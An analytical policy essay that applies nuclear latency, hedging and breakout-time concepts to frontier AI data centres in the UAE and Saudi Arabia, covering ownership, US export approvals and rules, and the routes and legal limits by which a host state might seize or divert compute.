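# AI Clusters Hosted in the Gulf as Latent Frontier Capability: Seizure, Redirection and Breakout Time

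## Nuclear latency and its application to AI clusters

Nuclear latency is a state's ability to build nuclear weapons quickly without having built any. Researchers who study nuclear proliferation apply the idea to countries such as Japan, whose civilian nuclear industry already contains much of what a weapons programme would need. A similar question now arises about frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies train these models in very large computing installations, some of which are, or will be, in the Persian Gulf. In May 2025 President Donald Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to build frontier AI data centres there. American companies supply the chips and often run the installations, while the host government controls the land and the law. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers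 overseas* (2026) treats this divided control as a security problem for the United States.

If a Gulf government took over an AI cluster on its territory, it might use the cluster to train its own frontier model. Nuclear analysts have long asked how quickly a state could switch a uranium plant to making weapons and whether anyone could stop it in that time, and both questions also apply to a cluster that a government might take over.

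### Latency, hedging and breakout

In the 1960s, forecasters expected dozens of nuclear-armed states. In *Never Say Never Again* (*International Security*, Winter 2002–03), Levite asked why so few had appeared and introduced an explanation based on nuclear hedging, in which a state develops the capabilities it would need for nuclear weapons but chooses to go no further for now.

Writers in the field use latency and hedging loosely, sometimes interchangeably. Levite and Dalton (2026), in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold*, reserve latency for capabilities that pile up as a by-product of peaceful or other military programmes, without any plan for a bomb. Eisenstadt (2023), in *Iran's Nuclear Hedging Strategy*, counts any capability to develop nuclear weapons as latency, whatever the state intends, and defines hedging as latency plus intent. Eisenstadt's usage suits AI clusters better, because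 an observer can then establish what a state could do before settling what it wants. Latency in this sense is the bare ability. Hedging means keeping it on purpose, as insurance or as something to bargain with. (Computer engineers use "latency" for network delay, which is a separate matter.)

Levite and Dalton add a rough time scale. A latent state is more than two years from a weapon, and a hedging state is more than six months away. A state at the nuclear threshold could have at least one explosive device within about three to six months of deciding to build it. Beyond that stage, the time needed falls to weeks, and then to the hours or days that India and Pakistan would have needed in the 1990s to assemble components they stored separately.

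Japan fits the scale badly. It has been able to separate plutonium, one of the two bomb materials, since the 1970s, and Levite and Dalton judge that it could probably develop nuclear weapons within months. Yet they find little public evidence of active plans to do so. Japan is therefore at the bottom of the scale on intent despite being near the threshold on time, so a short time to a bomb is weak evidence that a government means to build one.

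Iran reached its position differently. By Eisenstadt's account, it ran a secret crash programme to make weapons from 1999 to 2003, and largely stopped the weapons work after the programme became public and American troops invaded neighbouring Iraq. It turned to hedging after further secret work came to light in 2009. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the country's nuclear capability to a car whose engine and gearbox exist as separate parts. Israel and the United States struck the programme in 2025 and 2026.

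Breakout is the open move from latency to a weapon. Most states have promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state can break out by using its inspected plants to make weapons material, or it can leave the treaty first, as only North Korea has done. Analysts call the secret version sneak-out, in which the state makes the material at an undeclared site. According to Eisenstadt, Libya, Iraq, North Korea, Syria and Iran all tried this, and other states or inspectors caught each of them before it succeeded. In a creep-out, a state gradually expands its permitted activities until it could build a weapon quickly.

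For an AI cluster, breakout would mean openly seizing it. The secret equivalent is diversion, in which the host uses the cluster for its own purposes while it seems to run as agreed.

### How analysts calculate nuclear breakout time

Nuclear breakout time is the time a state needs to make enough material for one bomb. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent of the isotope U-235, and weapons-grade uranium contains about 90 percent. Centrifuges, fast-spinning machines fed with uranium gas, raise the share in stages. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which take account of both the amount of material and the degree of enrichment. The IAEA's yardstick for one weapon is 25 kilograms of U-235 in highly enriched uranium. Making that from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a 2015 fact sheet by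 Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general for safeguards at the IAEA. Hence:

breakout time = work for one bomb ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran kept 5,060 first-generation IR-1 centrifuges enriching uranium. Heinonen and Henderson (2015), in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink*, report that Washington credited each machine with 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year. At the upper figure, breakout time is 5,000 ÷ (5,060 × 1.0), or 0.99 years. This is the "one year" that the deal's supporters cited.

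The result depends heavily on how much work a machine really does, and estimates differed:

| SWU per machine per year | Where the figure comes from | Time to one bomb's material |
|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | Iran's own figure | 18 months |
| 0.9 | Low end of the American estimate | 13 months |
| 1.0 | High end of the American estimate | 12 months |
| 1.3 | Converted from a remark by Salehi in August 2014 | 9 months |

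Heinonen and Henderson put the last case lower, at seven or eight months. The simple division also ignores any head start, such as the 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium that the deal let Iran keep. Heinonen calculated that 9,000 IR-1s would need six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but only three starting from the larger stock of 3.5 percent enriched uranium that Iran held in early 2015. Enriching uranium to 20 percent takes about nine tenths of the work needed to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020).

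Washington wanted a breakout time of a full year because it thought that would be long enough to detect a violation and then respond by diplomacy or force. Heinonen divided the year into detection time and action time. If Iran did nothing to hide the violation, inspectors would take about two weeks at most to notice it, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did hide it, laboratories would need at least two months to analyse environmental samples and about another month for a second set. He thought this would leave other states only three or four months to act. Officials would spend some of that time convincing their own leaders, and then other governments, that a violation had occurred.

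Breakout time also excludes the time needed to turn the material into a weapon. Former American officials told reporters and analysts that this step could take Iran about another year, and a leaked Israeli assessment of June 2020 gave estimates of six months for the material and about two years for the bomb. Breakout time does not track intent either. The Arms Control Association points out that Iran's breakout time fell from 12 months to between three and six months during 2019 and 2020, while the US State Department still saw no decision in Tehran to build a weapon.

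### Chips, clusters and training runs

Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, computing power (compute) and people with the skill to combine them. Compute comes from specialised processors called AI chips, and companies link thousands of these into clusters that can work on a single task. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that governments can control compute more readily than the other ingredients because chips are physical objects, so officials can count them or block their shipment. Data and algorithms are harder to control because they are easy to copy.

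A model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. During training, the cluster processes a vast body of data and adjusts the weights until they hold what the model has learned. This takes an enormous number of operations, and that number has grown fast. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, 10,000 times as many as for OpenAI's GPT-2.

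Running a trained model takes far less compute than training it, and anyone who can read the weights can run the model without training it again. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone may download these open-weight models.

The length of a training run follows from a division much like the one for centrifuges:

training time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation)

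Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. It stays below 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. Since clusters contain chips of different generations, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

### The compute and uranium analogy

Sastry and colleagues compared AI chips to uranium. Miners and mills turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, which enrichment plants make into low- or high-enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models below or above some level of capability. Both chains are long and expensive, and outsiders could monitor both. Strictly, though, chips process data, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Breakout calculations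 need this second comparison because they divide the work required by the capacity of the machines doing it.

Other AI policy proposals draw on nuclear precedents. Belfield proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA, backed by an agreement under which only states with certified regulation could import the most advanced chips. He bases his case partly on how concentrated the chip supply chain is. Many steps in AI chip production have one to three manufacturers, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, includes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a plan modelled on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace". The plan would share the benefits of AI with participating states and restrict other states' access to essential inputs.

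*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, applies the term "breakout time" to AI and asks whether dismantling data centres, chips or chip factories would lengthen it. It also raises the concern that a state that already has AI systems able to automate AI research may have a very short breakout time even with limited compute, a difficulty that enrichment plants do not pose.

The nuclear analogy is weakest for model weights, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Knowing how to design a bomb has seldom been enough to get one, because the fissile material is so hard to make, whereas a copied set of weights is a finished product. Advanced AI data centres in the Gulf may hold their operators' weights as well as their chips, and a host that managed to read a frontier model's weights would have that model without training it. An open-weight model is more like partly enriched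 uranium, because a state could start from one and do only the remaining work. How much work this saves depends on how far the open model trails the frontier.

The compute needed for a frontier model also rises over time, whereas the nuclear benchmark stays at 25 kilograms of U-235. A model counts as frontier only in comparison with the best models elsewhere, so a state that spends two years preparing will need more compute than it would have needed at the start.

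### A state's own capacity and a hosted cluster

In *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy*, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) recommend that European governments deliberately pursue "AI latency", the ability to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis. They argue that Europe cannot afford to compete at the frontier, citing an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But they also argue that if Europe only adopts foreign AI, it has nothing to fall back on when a supplier or a foreign government cuts off access. They take Japan's nuclear industry as the clearest example of this kind of reserve capability.

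The plan has five elements. The first is a standing programme for practising how to adapt open-weight models and distil them, which means training a smaller model to reproduce what a larger one does. Participating countries would also invest in shared datasets and domestic compute, and would train and keep specialists for every stage of model-building. Their governments would get used to switching between suppliers. Finally, they would agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis, such as sudden export restrictions, so that they don't spend the first weeks arguing over whether one has begun. Ward-Jackson and McBride expect a coalition of willing countries to move first, because waiting for all of Europe to agree could make the plan fail.

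On the definitions above, this is hedging, since governments would build the option on purpose. It also aims below the frontier. The larger difference from the Gulf case is who holds the capacity. Ward-Jackson and McBride want Europeans, and not only foreign vendors, to own the compute and know how to use it.

A hosted cluster is located in one state, the host, and run by a company from another, the operator, which may not own the equipment. The host may have many chips on its territory but lack the passwords, software and engineers needed to use them. Eisenstadt, like Levite and Dalton, defines a threshold state by what it can produce with its own capabilities. A hosted cluster does not meet that standard while only the operator can make it work. Whether it counts as latent capability depends on how hard it would be for the host to run it without the operator.

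### The four stages and the response window

Iran owned and ran its centrifuges, so the nuclear calculation could begin with machines already in the state's hands. For a hosted cluster the count has to begin earlier, when the host government decides to break out:

breakout time = time to take the cluster + time to gain working control + time to prepare the run + time to train

The host first takes possession of the cluster, by force or by legal order. It gains working control later, once it can run its own jobs on the chips and keep the power, cooling and network running, perhaps without the operator's staff. To prepare the training run, the host has to assemble data, code and a team, and test them together on the machines. Training then takes the time calculated by the earlier division, plus the time for further tuning after the main run. Only the training stage has a close counterpart in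 the centrifuge formula.

If the stages overlap, the sum of their durations is an upper limit. A host government could recruit engineers and collect data years in advance, for ordinary commercial reasons, and rehearse on a smaller cluster of its own. Little preparation would then remain after the decision to break out, much as a creep-out shortens the final dash to a bomb. But if the host never completes the second stage, getting the chips to accept its jobs, the breakout won't produce a model, however many chips it has taken.

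Other states have less than the whole breakout time in which to react, because they must first notice:

response window = breakout time − time until others notice

Outside governments can stop a breakout if they decide and act in the window between its detection and its completion. If a breakout takes 12 months and hidden work stays undetected for three, as in the Iranian figures, that window is nine months. An open seizure of a cluster would be obvious almost at once, leaving nearly the full breakout time for a response. Quiet diversion would probably take longer, since the host could use only as much of the cluster as it could conceal, but it could still leave a shorter window if most of the run were over before anyone found out.

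*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses "response window" in a related sense, to mean the time a country has to act on a rival's secret advance while both are supposed to be pausing frontier development. In its model, compute doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that cheats needs steadily less time to reach the frozen frontier. The window is set by the time a country six months behind would need to catch up, which falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. The agreement stops being worth its monitoring costs in month 18.9, when the window drops below 6.89 months. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real country.

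The mechanism applies to the Gulf only in part. A cluster that grows every year would shorten any given training run. But because no pause is in effect, the run needed to reach the frontier also grows. The response window could therefore widen or narrow, depending on whether the cluster or the required run grows faster.

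## Who owns, runs and supplies the AI clusters in the Gulf

Most of the AI capacity that Gulf governments have announced has not been built yet. National and American companies own the existing capacity, in a mix that varies by site. Two national companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, lead the building. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain, which belongs to the Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

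Companies usually state the size of an AI data centre in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, while export approvals are given in numbers of chips. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) equates 100 MW with about 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that most Gulf deals involve. This rough ratio allows the two to be compared, and implies that one gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, would power about 350,000 chips.

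### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest project is a 5 GW campus that begins with a 1 GW data centre, and G42 leads the consortium of American partners behind it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The American and Emirati presidents attended the launch in May 2025, and their governments set up the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership as a framework for the work.

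The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, where G42's partners are OpenAI, Nvidia, the cloud company Oracle, the network-equipment maker Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Sources told Reuters that the other 4 GW will probably go to several sites around the country, because Iranian attacks in 2026 made officials rethink the single campus (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, The Straits Times, 2026).

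The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were probably not yet running in mid-November 2026. In late October, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026), they were still due to start that year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry in the research group's directory of large data centres, still showed 0 MW on 18 November. Epoch AI estimated that the first two buildings would start work around 1 December, based on a comparison with a similar building in the emirate of Ajman that is itself more than a year late. Epoch AI's latest satellite image dates from November 2025, three months before the war with Iran began.

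The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* gives a higher figure, with the campus's "first 500-megawatts" due in 2026. But Epoch AI saw only two buildings under construction in late 2025, each planned for 100 MW, so 200 MW is better supported.

Epoch AI puts those 200 MW at 253,000 H100-equivalents. It projects about 2.02 million for the full gigawatt, which it expects in January 2028. The projection implies 60 percent more compute per megawatt, presumably because the later buildings would get newer chips. It also assumes eight more buildings, none of which was clearly under construction in the last image.

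### Microsoft's and Amazon's sites

Microsoft bought a minority stake in G42 for $1.5 billion in April 2024 and took a seat on its board. Under the arrangement that followed, G42 owns and runs the data centres, while Microsoft operates its Azure cloud service in a separate enclave inside them (Chavez 2025, *U.S. AI Statecraft*). In September 2024 the US government approved exports of advanced chips to a Microsoft-operated facility in the UAE on these terms.

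A contract between the two companies, the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, governs the enclave. Despite its name, the American and Emirati governments are not parties to it, although both had a say in the text. It commits G42 to American export law and to security standards for Microsoft's technology. A joint committee is supposed to meet every quarter to check compliance, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. The agreement appears to cover only systems that Microsoft operates, so G42's other clusters would fall outside it.

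Amazon's existing data centres in the UAE and Bahrain provide general cloud services, and Iranian strikes damaged three of them in March 2026. Its larger AI plans are in Saudi Arabia. In May 2025, Amazon and Humain agreed to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone", in addition to a $5.3 billion cloud project that Amazon was preparing to launch in 2026. Fortune (2025) reported a further deal that November to put 150,000 Nvidia chips in the Riyadh zone. At Just Security's ratio, the chips would need about 430 MW.

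### Humain's sites

Humain's first deal with Nvidia, also from May 2025, covered 18,000 GB300s, a Blackwell model, as the start of a 500 MW network of "AI factories". Those chips would use only about a tenth of that capacity. Humain later spoke of 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them for sites in the United States.

Construction has been slower than these numbers suggest. Humain's chief executive told Bloomberg that sites of up to 100 MW each in Riyadh and Dammam would open in the second quarter of 2026, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia's Humain to launch data centers with US chips*. Just Security confirms only that Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025 and that some government services reportedly use them. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a separate cluster, using chips from Nvidia's main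 American rival, AMD, now serves customers. Humain, AMD and Cisco plan to add up to 250 MW from 2027 and reach 1 GW in total by 2030.

In October 2026 Humain announced another 84 MW with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the company's estimate of about 27,000 chips, with the first due before the end of the year. Humain has also begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI plans a 500 MW data centre with Humain, starting with about 18,000 GB300s to train its Grok models, according to Middle East AI News' *xAI to build 500MW Saudi AI data centre with HUMAIN*. Nvidia's first tranche for Humain is the same number of chips, so the two announcements may refer to the same hardware, and adding up the Saudi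 announcements would risk counting some capacity twice.

The table separates plans from approvals and from working machines. A dash stands where there is no confirmed figure.

| Project | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Operating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE-US campus | 5 GW, including 1 GW for Stargate UAE | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025); no licence needed since July 2026 | A first batch by May 2026, of unstated size | 0 MW at Stargate UAE in mid-November 2026 |
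| Humain with Nvidia | 500 MW, then 84 MW more | Up to 35,000 GB300s (November 2025) | Some Blackwell chips from December 2025 | Some government services, reportedly |
| Humain with AMD and Cisco | 1 GW by 2030 | – | AMD MI355X chips | In service, size not stated |
| Amazon–Humain AI Zone | 150,000 chips | – | – | – |
| xAI–Humain | 500 MW | – | – | – |
| Oxagon | 1.5 GW | – | – | First 100 MW under construction |

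### Ownership, operation and the host's share

Chavez finds that in most of these deals the host country owns the physical infrastructure through a local partner. That would normally include the building and its electrical and cooling equipment. Other parties may own the computing hardware or run the software.

| Site | Building | Chips | Operator | Host's share of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
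| Stargate UAE | G42 | Probably G42 | G42 for the facility; OpenAI, Oracle and others for the AI systems | Not published |
| Microsoft in the UAE | G42 | Licensed for a Microsoft-run facility | Microsoft for the cloud; G42 for the facility | G42 uses it as a customer |
| Amazon–Humain AI Zone | Not disclosed | Amazon's servers | Amazon for the cloud | Not published; Humain builds its own models there |
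| Humain's AI factories | Humain | Humain | Humain | All of it, in the original plan |

Stargate UAE is the hardest of these to classify. G42 pays for it and owns the campus. Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips as well, with OpenAI as the user. If so, an Emirati company would own a cluster whose daily work an American company directs. Chavez noted in October 2025 that the partners had still not settled the details of operational governance.

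A preliminary US-UAE understanding from 2025 comes closest to setting an agreed national share. Press reports say it covers up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, of which 400,000 would go to American companies building in the UAE and 100,000 to G42, giving the host one fifth. But this divides chips by buyer, and a buyer can rent them out. If G42's chips go into Stargate UAE and OpenAI uses them, the Emirati state may have much less than a fifth of the compute for its own work, even though it legally owns the machines.

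The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 MW in Humain's latest expansion are for an American customer, which Humain did not name. That leaves 34 MW, or 40 percent, for everyone else. By contrast, Saudi officials had described the original AI factories as a sovereign asset for training national models.

### The November 2025 approvals and their conditions

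After the May 2025 announcements, every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia still needed a US licence. Just before Trump's visit, the Commerce Department had withdrawn a Biden-era system that sorted countries into tiers, but the older licensing rules remained in force. The department approved the first large sales only in November 2025, when it allowed G42 and Humain to buy up to 35,000 GB300s each.

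This was far less than they wanted. G42 had sought 100,000 chips a year. At Just Security's ratio, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would take about 70,000 chips, twice what G42 was approved to buy. The company would have needed further licences or chips licensed to its American partners. Deliveries were also slow. In May 2026 the Emirati ambassador in Washington confirmed that a first batch had arrived but did not say how many chips it contained.

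The US approvals required "rigorous security and reporting", and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, was to monitor compliance, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. G42 was to run its chips under a compliance scheme called the Regulated Technology Environment. The Standard, a Kenyan newspaper, reports that the department had approved the scheme. Writing shortly before the approvals, Chavez expected licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and personnel, require activity logs and audits, and give American officials a right of inspection.

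These terms mainly address the fear that China might obtain the chips or use them remotely. None of the reported conditions would stop G42 or Humain from training its own frontier model, though Washington could have learned of such a run through logs and inspections.

### The July 2026 export rule

A new American rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, took effect on 10 July 2026. It moves the UAE out of two country groups that face extra controls because of chemical, biological and missile risks, and into Country Group A:5, which consists largely of long-standing American allies.

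The United States formally requires a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to any country, but BIS enforces this only for certain groups of countries. The UAE had just left one of those groups, which would have ended enforcement for the whole country. BIS instead kept the requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients.

That list includes Emirati government agencies, among them the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces. Their approval has no expiry date, but it does not cover state-owned corporations or the agencies' contractors and grantees. The list also includes eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

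The only Emirati companies on it are G42, including its subsidiary G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42, another G42 business. Their approval covers advanced computing items. The law firm Steptoe points out that it does not give them the wider exemption for military and dual-use goods that government agencies and the eight American companies received. The approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS announces otherwise. If G42 and Core42 have not become US companies by then, they must apply again to keep their status.

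The passage that sets this deadline does not define an American company. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. In July 2026 the company was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan in *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). Such a sale could leave American investors well short of a majority.

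Other Emirati companies still need licences. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund with links to G42, is not on the list, although BIS intends to look favourably on applications to supply it with chips and servers. Any company can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser.

The exemption applies only when the final recipient and every end user are on the list, so G42 cannot use its status to supply a state oil company with chips. The exemption also covers transfers inside the UAE. As the rule is worded, an American company on the list could sell the chips in its Emirati data centre to a government ministry without a US licence. Part 744 of the export regulations, which controls dangerous end uses and end users, would still apply.

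### Whether the earlier security conditions still apply

Critics argue that the rule removed the safeguards of November 2025. According to Just Security's analysis, G42 can now buy millions of chips without the conditions on earlier shipments, and the limits on Chinese companies' remote access have also ended because Washington had imposed them through licences. Eastland and King confirm in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* that the rule does not cap quantities. Combs (2026) reports in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* that Talal Al Kaissi, the head of Core42, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the change would strengthen AI security.

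The critics are largely right about new purchases. Licence conditions do not apply to sales that need no licence, and the rule does not replace them with reporting or inspection duties for AI chips. Their case is weaker for chips that G42 had already received under licence, since the rule does not cancel the terms of past approvals. They also overstate the freedom of Emirati companies, because only G42 and Core42 gained the exemption, at first for about nine months.

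Some safeguards do not depend on new licences. Microsoft's contract with G42 still covers the systems that Microsoft operates. G42 is also piloting a monitoring system, the Common Operating Picture, which the embassy says gives American partners a real-time, cryptographically verified view of the workloads on American chips in the UAE. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, welcomed the system but called it voluntary. G42 could presumably withdraw, although doing so shortly before April 2027 would risk its export status. Government agencies have no such deadline, and the embassy does not describe the system as covering clusters that they might buy for themselves.

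### Buying chips instead of seizing them

The Emirati state can now order advanced chips for itself and install them in a building it owns and staffs. With its own cluster, the government would already have possession and working control, so it would gain less from a seizure, and a breakout would begin with preparing the training run.

Buying a cluster is slow, but most of the delay comes before any decision to break out. According to Just Security, connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE took an average of about 22 months before the war. A ministry that started in July 2026 would have its first 100 MW around May 2028, or late that year if the war added six months. It would also have to compete for chips, which American buyers already struggle to get. But in the equivalent of a nuclear creep-out, it could do all this openly, for ordinary government purposes, and none of it would count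 as breakout time.

The main weakness of this route is that it depends on Washington. BIS issued the rule without a public comment period and could probably withdraw it just as quickly. Withdrawal would stop further purchases but leave the chips already delivered in Emirati hands.

Seizing Stargate UAE at full size would quickly give the state possession of machines that were already connected, with ten times the power of that first 100 MW government site. Seizure would also remain possible after American sales had stopped. An Emirati government that wanted the option of training a frontier model would therefore do better to buy while relations are good. Seizure would become attractive mainly after a break with Washington, or if the state suddenly needed far more compute than it had bought.

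This comparison would change if G42 became American-owned. At present, if Epoch AI is right about who owns the chips, Stargate UAE's hardware belongs to a company that the national security adviser controls, so the state might not need to seize it. If Americans held a genuine majority stake in G42, the hardware would belong to a foreign company on Emirati soil, and taking it would mean expropriation. If the sale falls through and G42 loses its exemption, it will still keep the chips it has bought.

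### Saudi Arabia's position

Saudi Arabia gained nothing from the July rule. Humain still needs American licences for advanced chips, and its November 2025 approval came with a ceiling and with security and reporting conditions. The Saudi government has no general exemption like the one for Emirati ministries. As of October 2025, Chavez found no Saudi equivalent of the Acceleration Partnership or of Microsoft's agreement with G42, which left oversight to export licences, Saudi law and the companies' own compliance systems.

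Chavez judges, however, that Humain's AI factories give the host more autonomy than any other arrangement he compares, because Humain is to own and operate the whole installation. He also warns of "drift", in which an operator expands a site by a few thousand chips or a building at a time. Each addition may look compliant by itself, but the site eventually outgrows what American officials reviewed.

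The two states therefore face different limits. The UAE can buy chips without a licence, but American companies are to run the AI systems at its largest site. Saudi Arabia is to run its own AI factories but can fill them only as fast as the US government approves chip exports. Humain's November 2025 approval allowed it to buy 35,000 chips, which amount to about 100 MW. If Amazon installs the 150,000 chips announced for Riyadh, seizing them would give the kingdom more than four times that number.

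## What a host state must control before a cluster works for it

Soldiers could occupy a data centre in an afternoon, but their government could not train a model there until it could run its own jobs on the machines. At American-run sites, the operator's staff hold the accounts needed to do that. A government can also get the compute without soldiers, by renting it or ordering the operator to supply it. The first two stages of a breakout, taking the cluster and gaining working control of it, could therefore last anywhere from no time to a year.

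### Four routes to the compute

A host can begin with the compute that its own companies already control. G42 and Humain could assign their chips to a national training run and then bargain for more. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warn that Gulf companies with more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would be on track to build frontier-scale data centres. They count one of Nvidia's GB200 chips as about 2.5 H100s. G42 was reportedly promised 100,000 chips a year, so if all were GB200s, two years' supply would be about 500,000 H100-equivalents, above that threshold.

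On this route the host has working machines and trained staff from the first day, but it lacks the part of the cluster that foreign tenants use. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* describes a possible arrangement in which G42 owns an entire cluster and American companies have the exclusive right to rent their portion. A landlord in that position could decline to renew the leases when they end, without breaking any contract.

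The host can also use the law to order the operator to run government jobs or hand over access. If the company obeys, the host gets the chips, software and engineers together, which no other route offers. But an order binds only people within the government's reach, and the local staff may be unable to carry it out if colleagues in the United States control the systems. American export rules would give a company in Saudi Arabia grounds to refuse, because it would need a licence to transfer its servers to a ministry. In the UAE, the July 2026 rule removed that requirement for approved government agencies, so a company there would have weaker grounds to refuse unless Washington issued a new order.

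If the host diverts compute secretly, the operator's staff and suppliers keep working because they do not know about it. A national company that runs its own cluster could give part of it to a secret project. At an American-run site, the host would more likely be a customer whose real purpose the operator did not know. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy observe that American companies have limited visibility into what their customers do with the chips. The host gains working compute, but only as much as it can use without other customers noticing a shortage.

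Open seizure gives the host state the most hardware but the least help in using it. The host gets the building, the chips and any data the operator has left on them, but it may lose the accounts, keys, staff and manufacturers' support on the same day. Just Security lists an attempt to seize the chips as one of the Gulf states' options if AI became so strategically important that they wanted more control over it.

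### Expropriation law and government assurances

Emirati and Saudi law both let the state take private property if it pays compensation. Article 21 of the UAE constitution allows this only when the public benefit requires it, and the compensation must be just. Article 18 of Saudi Arabia's Basic Law of Governance has nearly the same rule, and the kingdom's new Investment Law, in force since 2025, gives investors similar protection. Neither constitutional article defines the public interest or sets a timetable. The rulers of both countries can make law by decree, so a local court would be unlikely to stop a takeover they ordered.

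How much property the state would have to expropriate differs by site. At Stargate UAE, G42 owns the campus and probably the chips, so the state would mainly be overriding the contracts of OpenAI and the other American partners. Taking Amazon's servers in Riyadh would mean expropriating foreign property. Customary international law allows this if the taking serves a public purpose, does not discriminate and is compensated. The United States has long insisted that the compensation be "prompt, adequate and effective".

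The injured company would still need a forum for its claim. The United States had no bilateral investment treaty in force with either country as of 2025, so an operator would depend heavily on the arbitration clauses in its contracts, such as the London clause in Microsoft's agreement with G42. A tribunal would typically need years to award money, and the host could use the chips in the meantime, so these rules make a seizure more expensive but don't delay it much.

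The legal basis for compelled access is harder to identify, because a state can use security, telecommunications or criminal law as well as rules written for data centres. Brookings notes that governments may have legal powers to make companies disclose data or change their operations, and that even close allies' laws do not always match American interests. Such an order need not transfer property, so the question of compensation might never arise.

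Promises between governments could restrain a host more than its own law does, but few existing ones are binding. War on the Rocks' *Silicon Statecraft* (2025) stresses that the Gulf arrangements are commercial and regulatory frameworks, not treaties. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted the host government to back any security measures with legal guarantees. The UAE has its own export controls on dual-use goods, which Hussain's *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation* (2026) describes as the only such system in the Gulf. Those controls can stop chips from leaving the country, but they do not prevent the government from using the chips at home.

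### Data embassies

A "data embassy" is a data centre, or part of one, where another state's law applies to the data. Estonia set up the best-known example in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of government records under a 2017 agreement that gives them protection much like an embassy's. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers keep their data in Bahrain's data centres under their home country's law.

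Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law in April 2025 that would create three types of hub. In a "private hub", a foreign government would have a data centre for its own use, under an agreement with the kingdom. In an "extended hub", a company would run the data centre under a similar agreement and serve customers under the foreign state's law. In a "virtual hub", a provider could store customers' data under the law of a foreign state that the kingdom had approved, but the site as a whole would not have special status.

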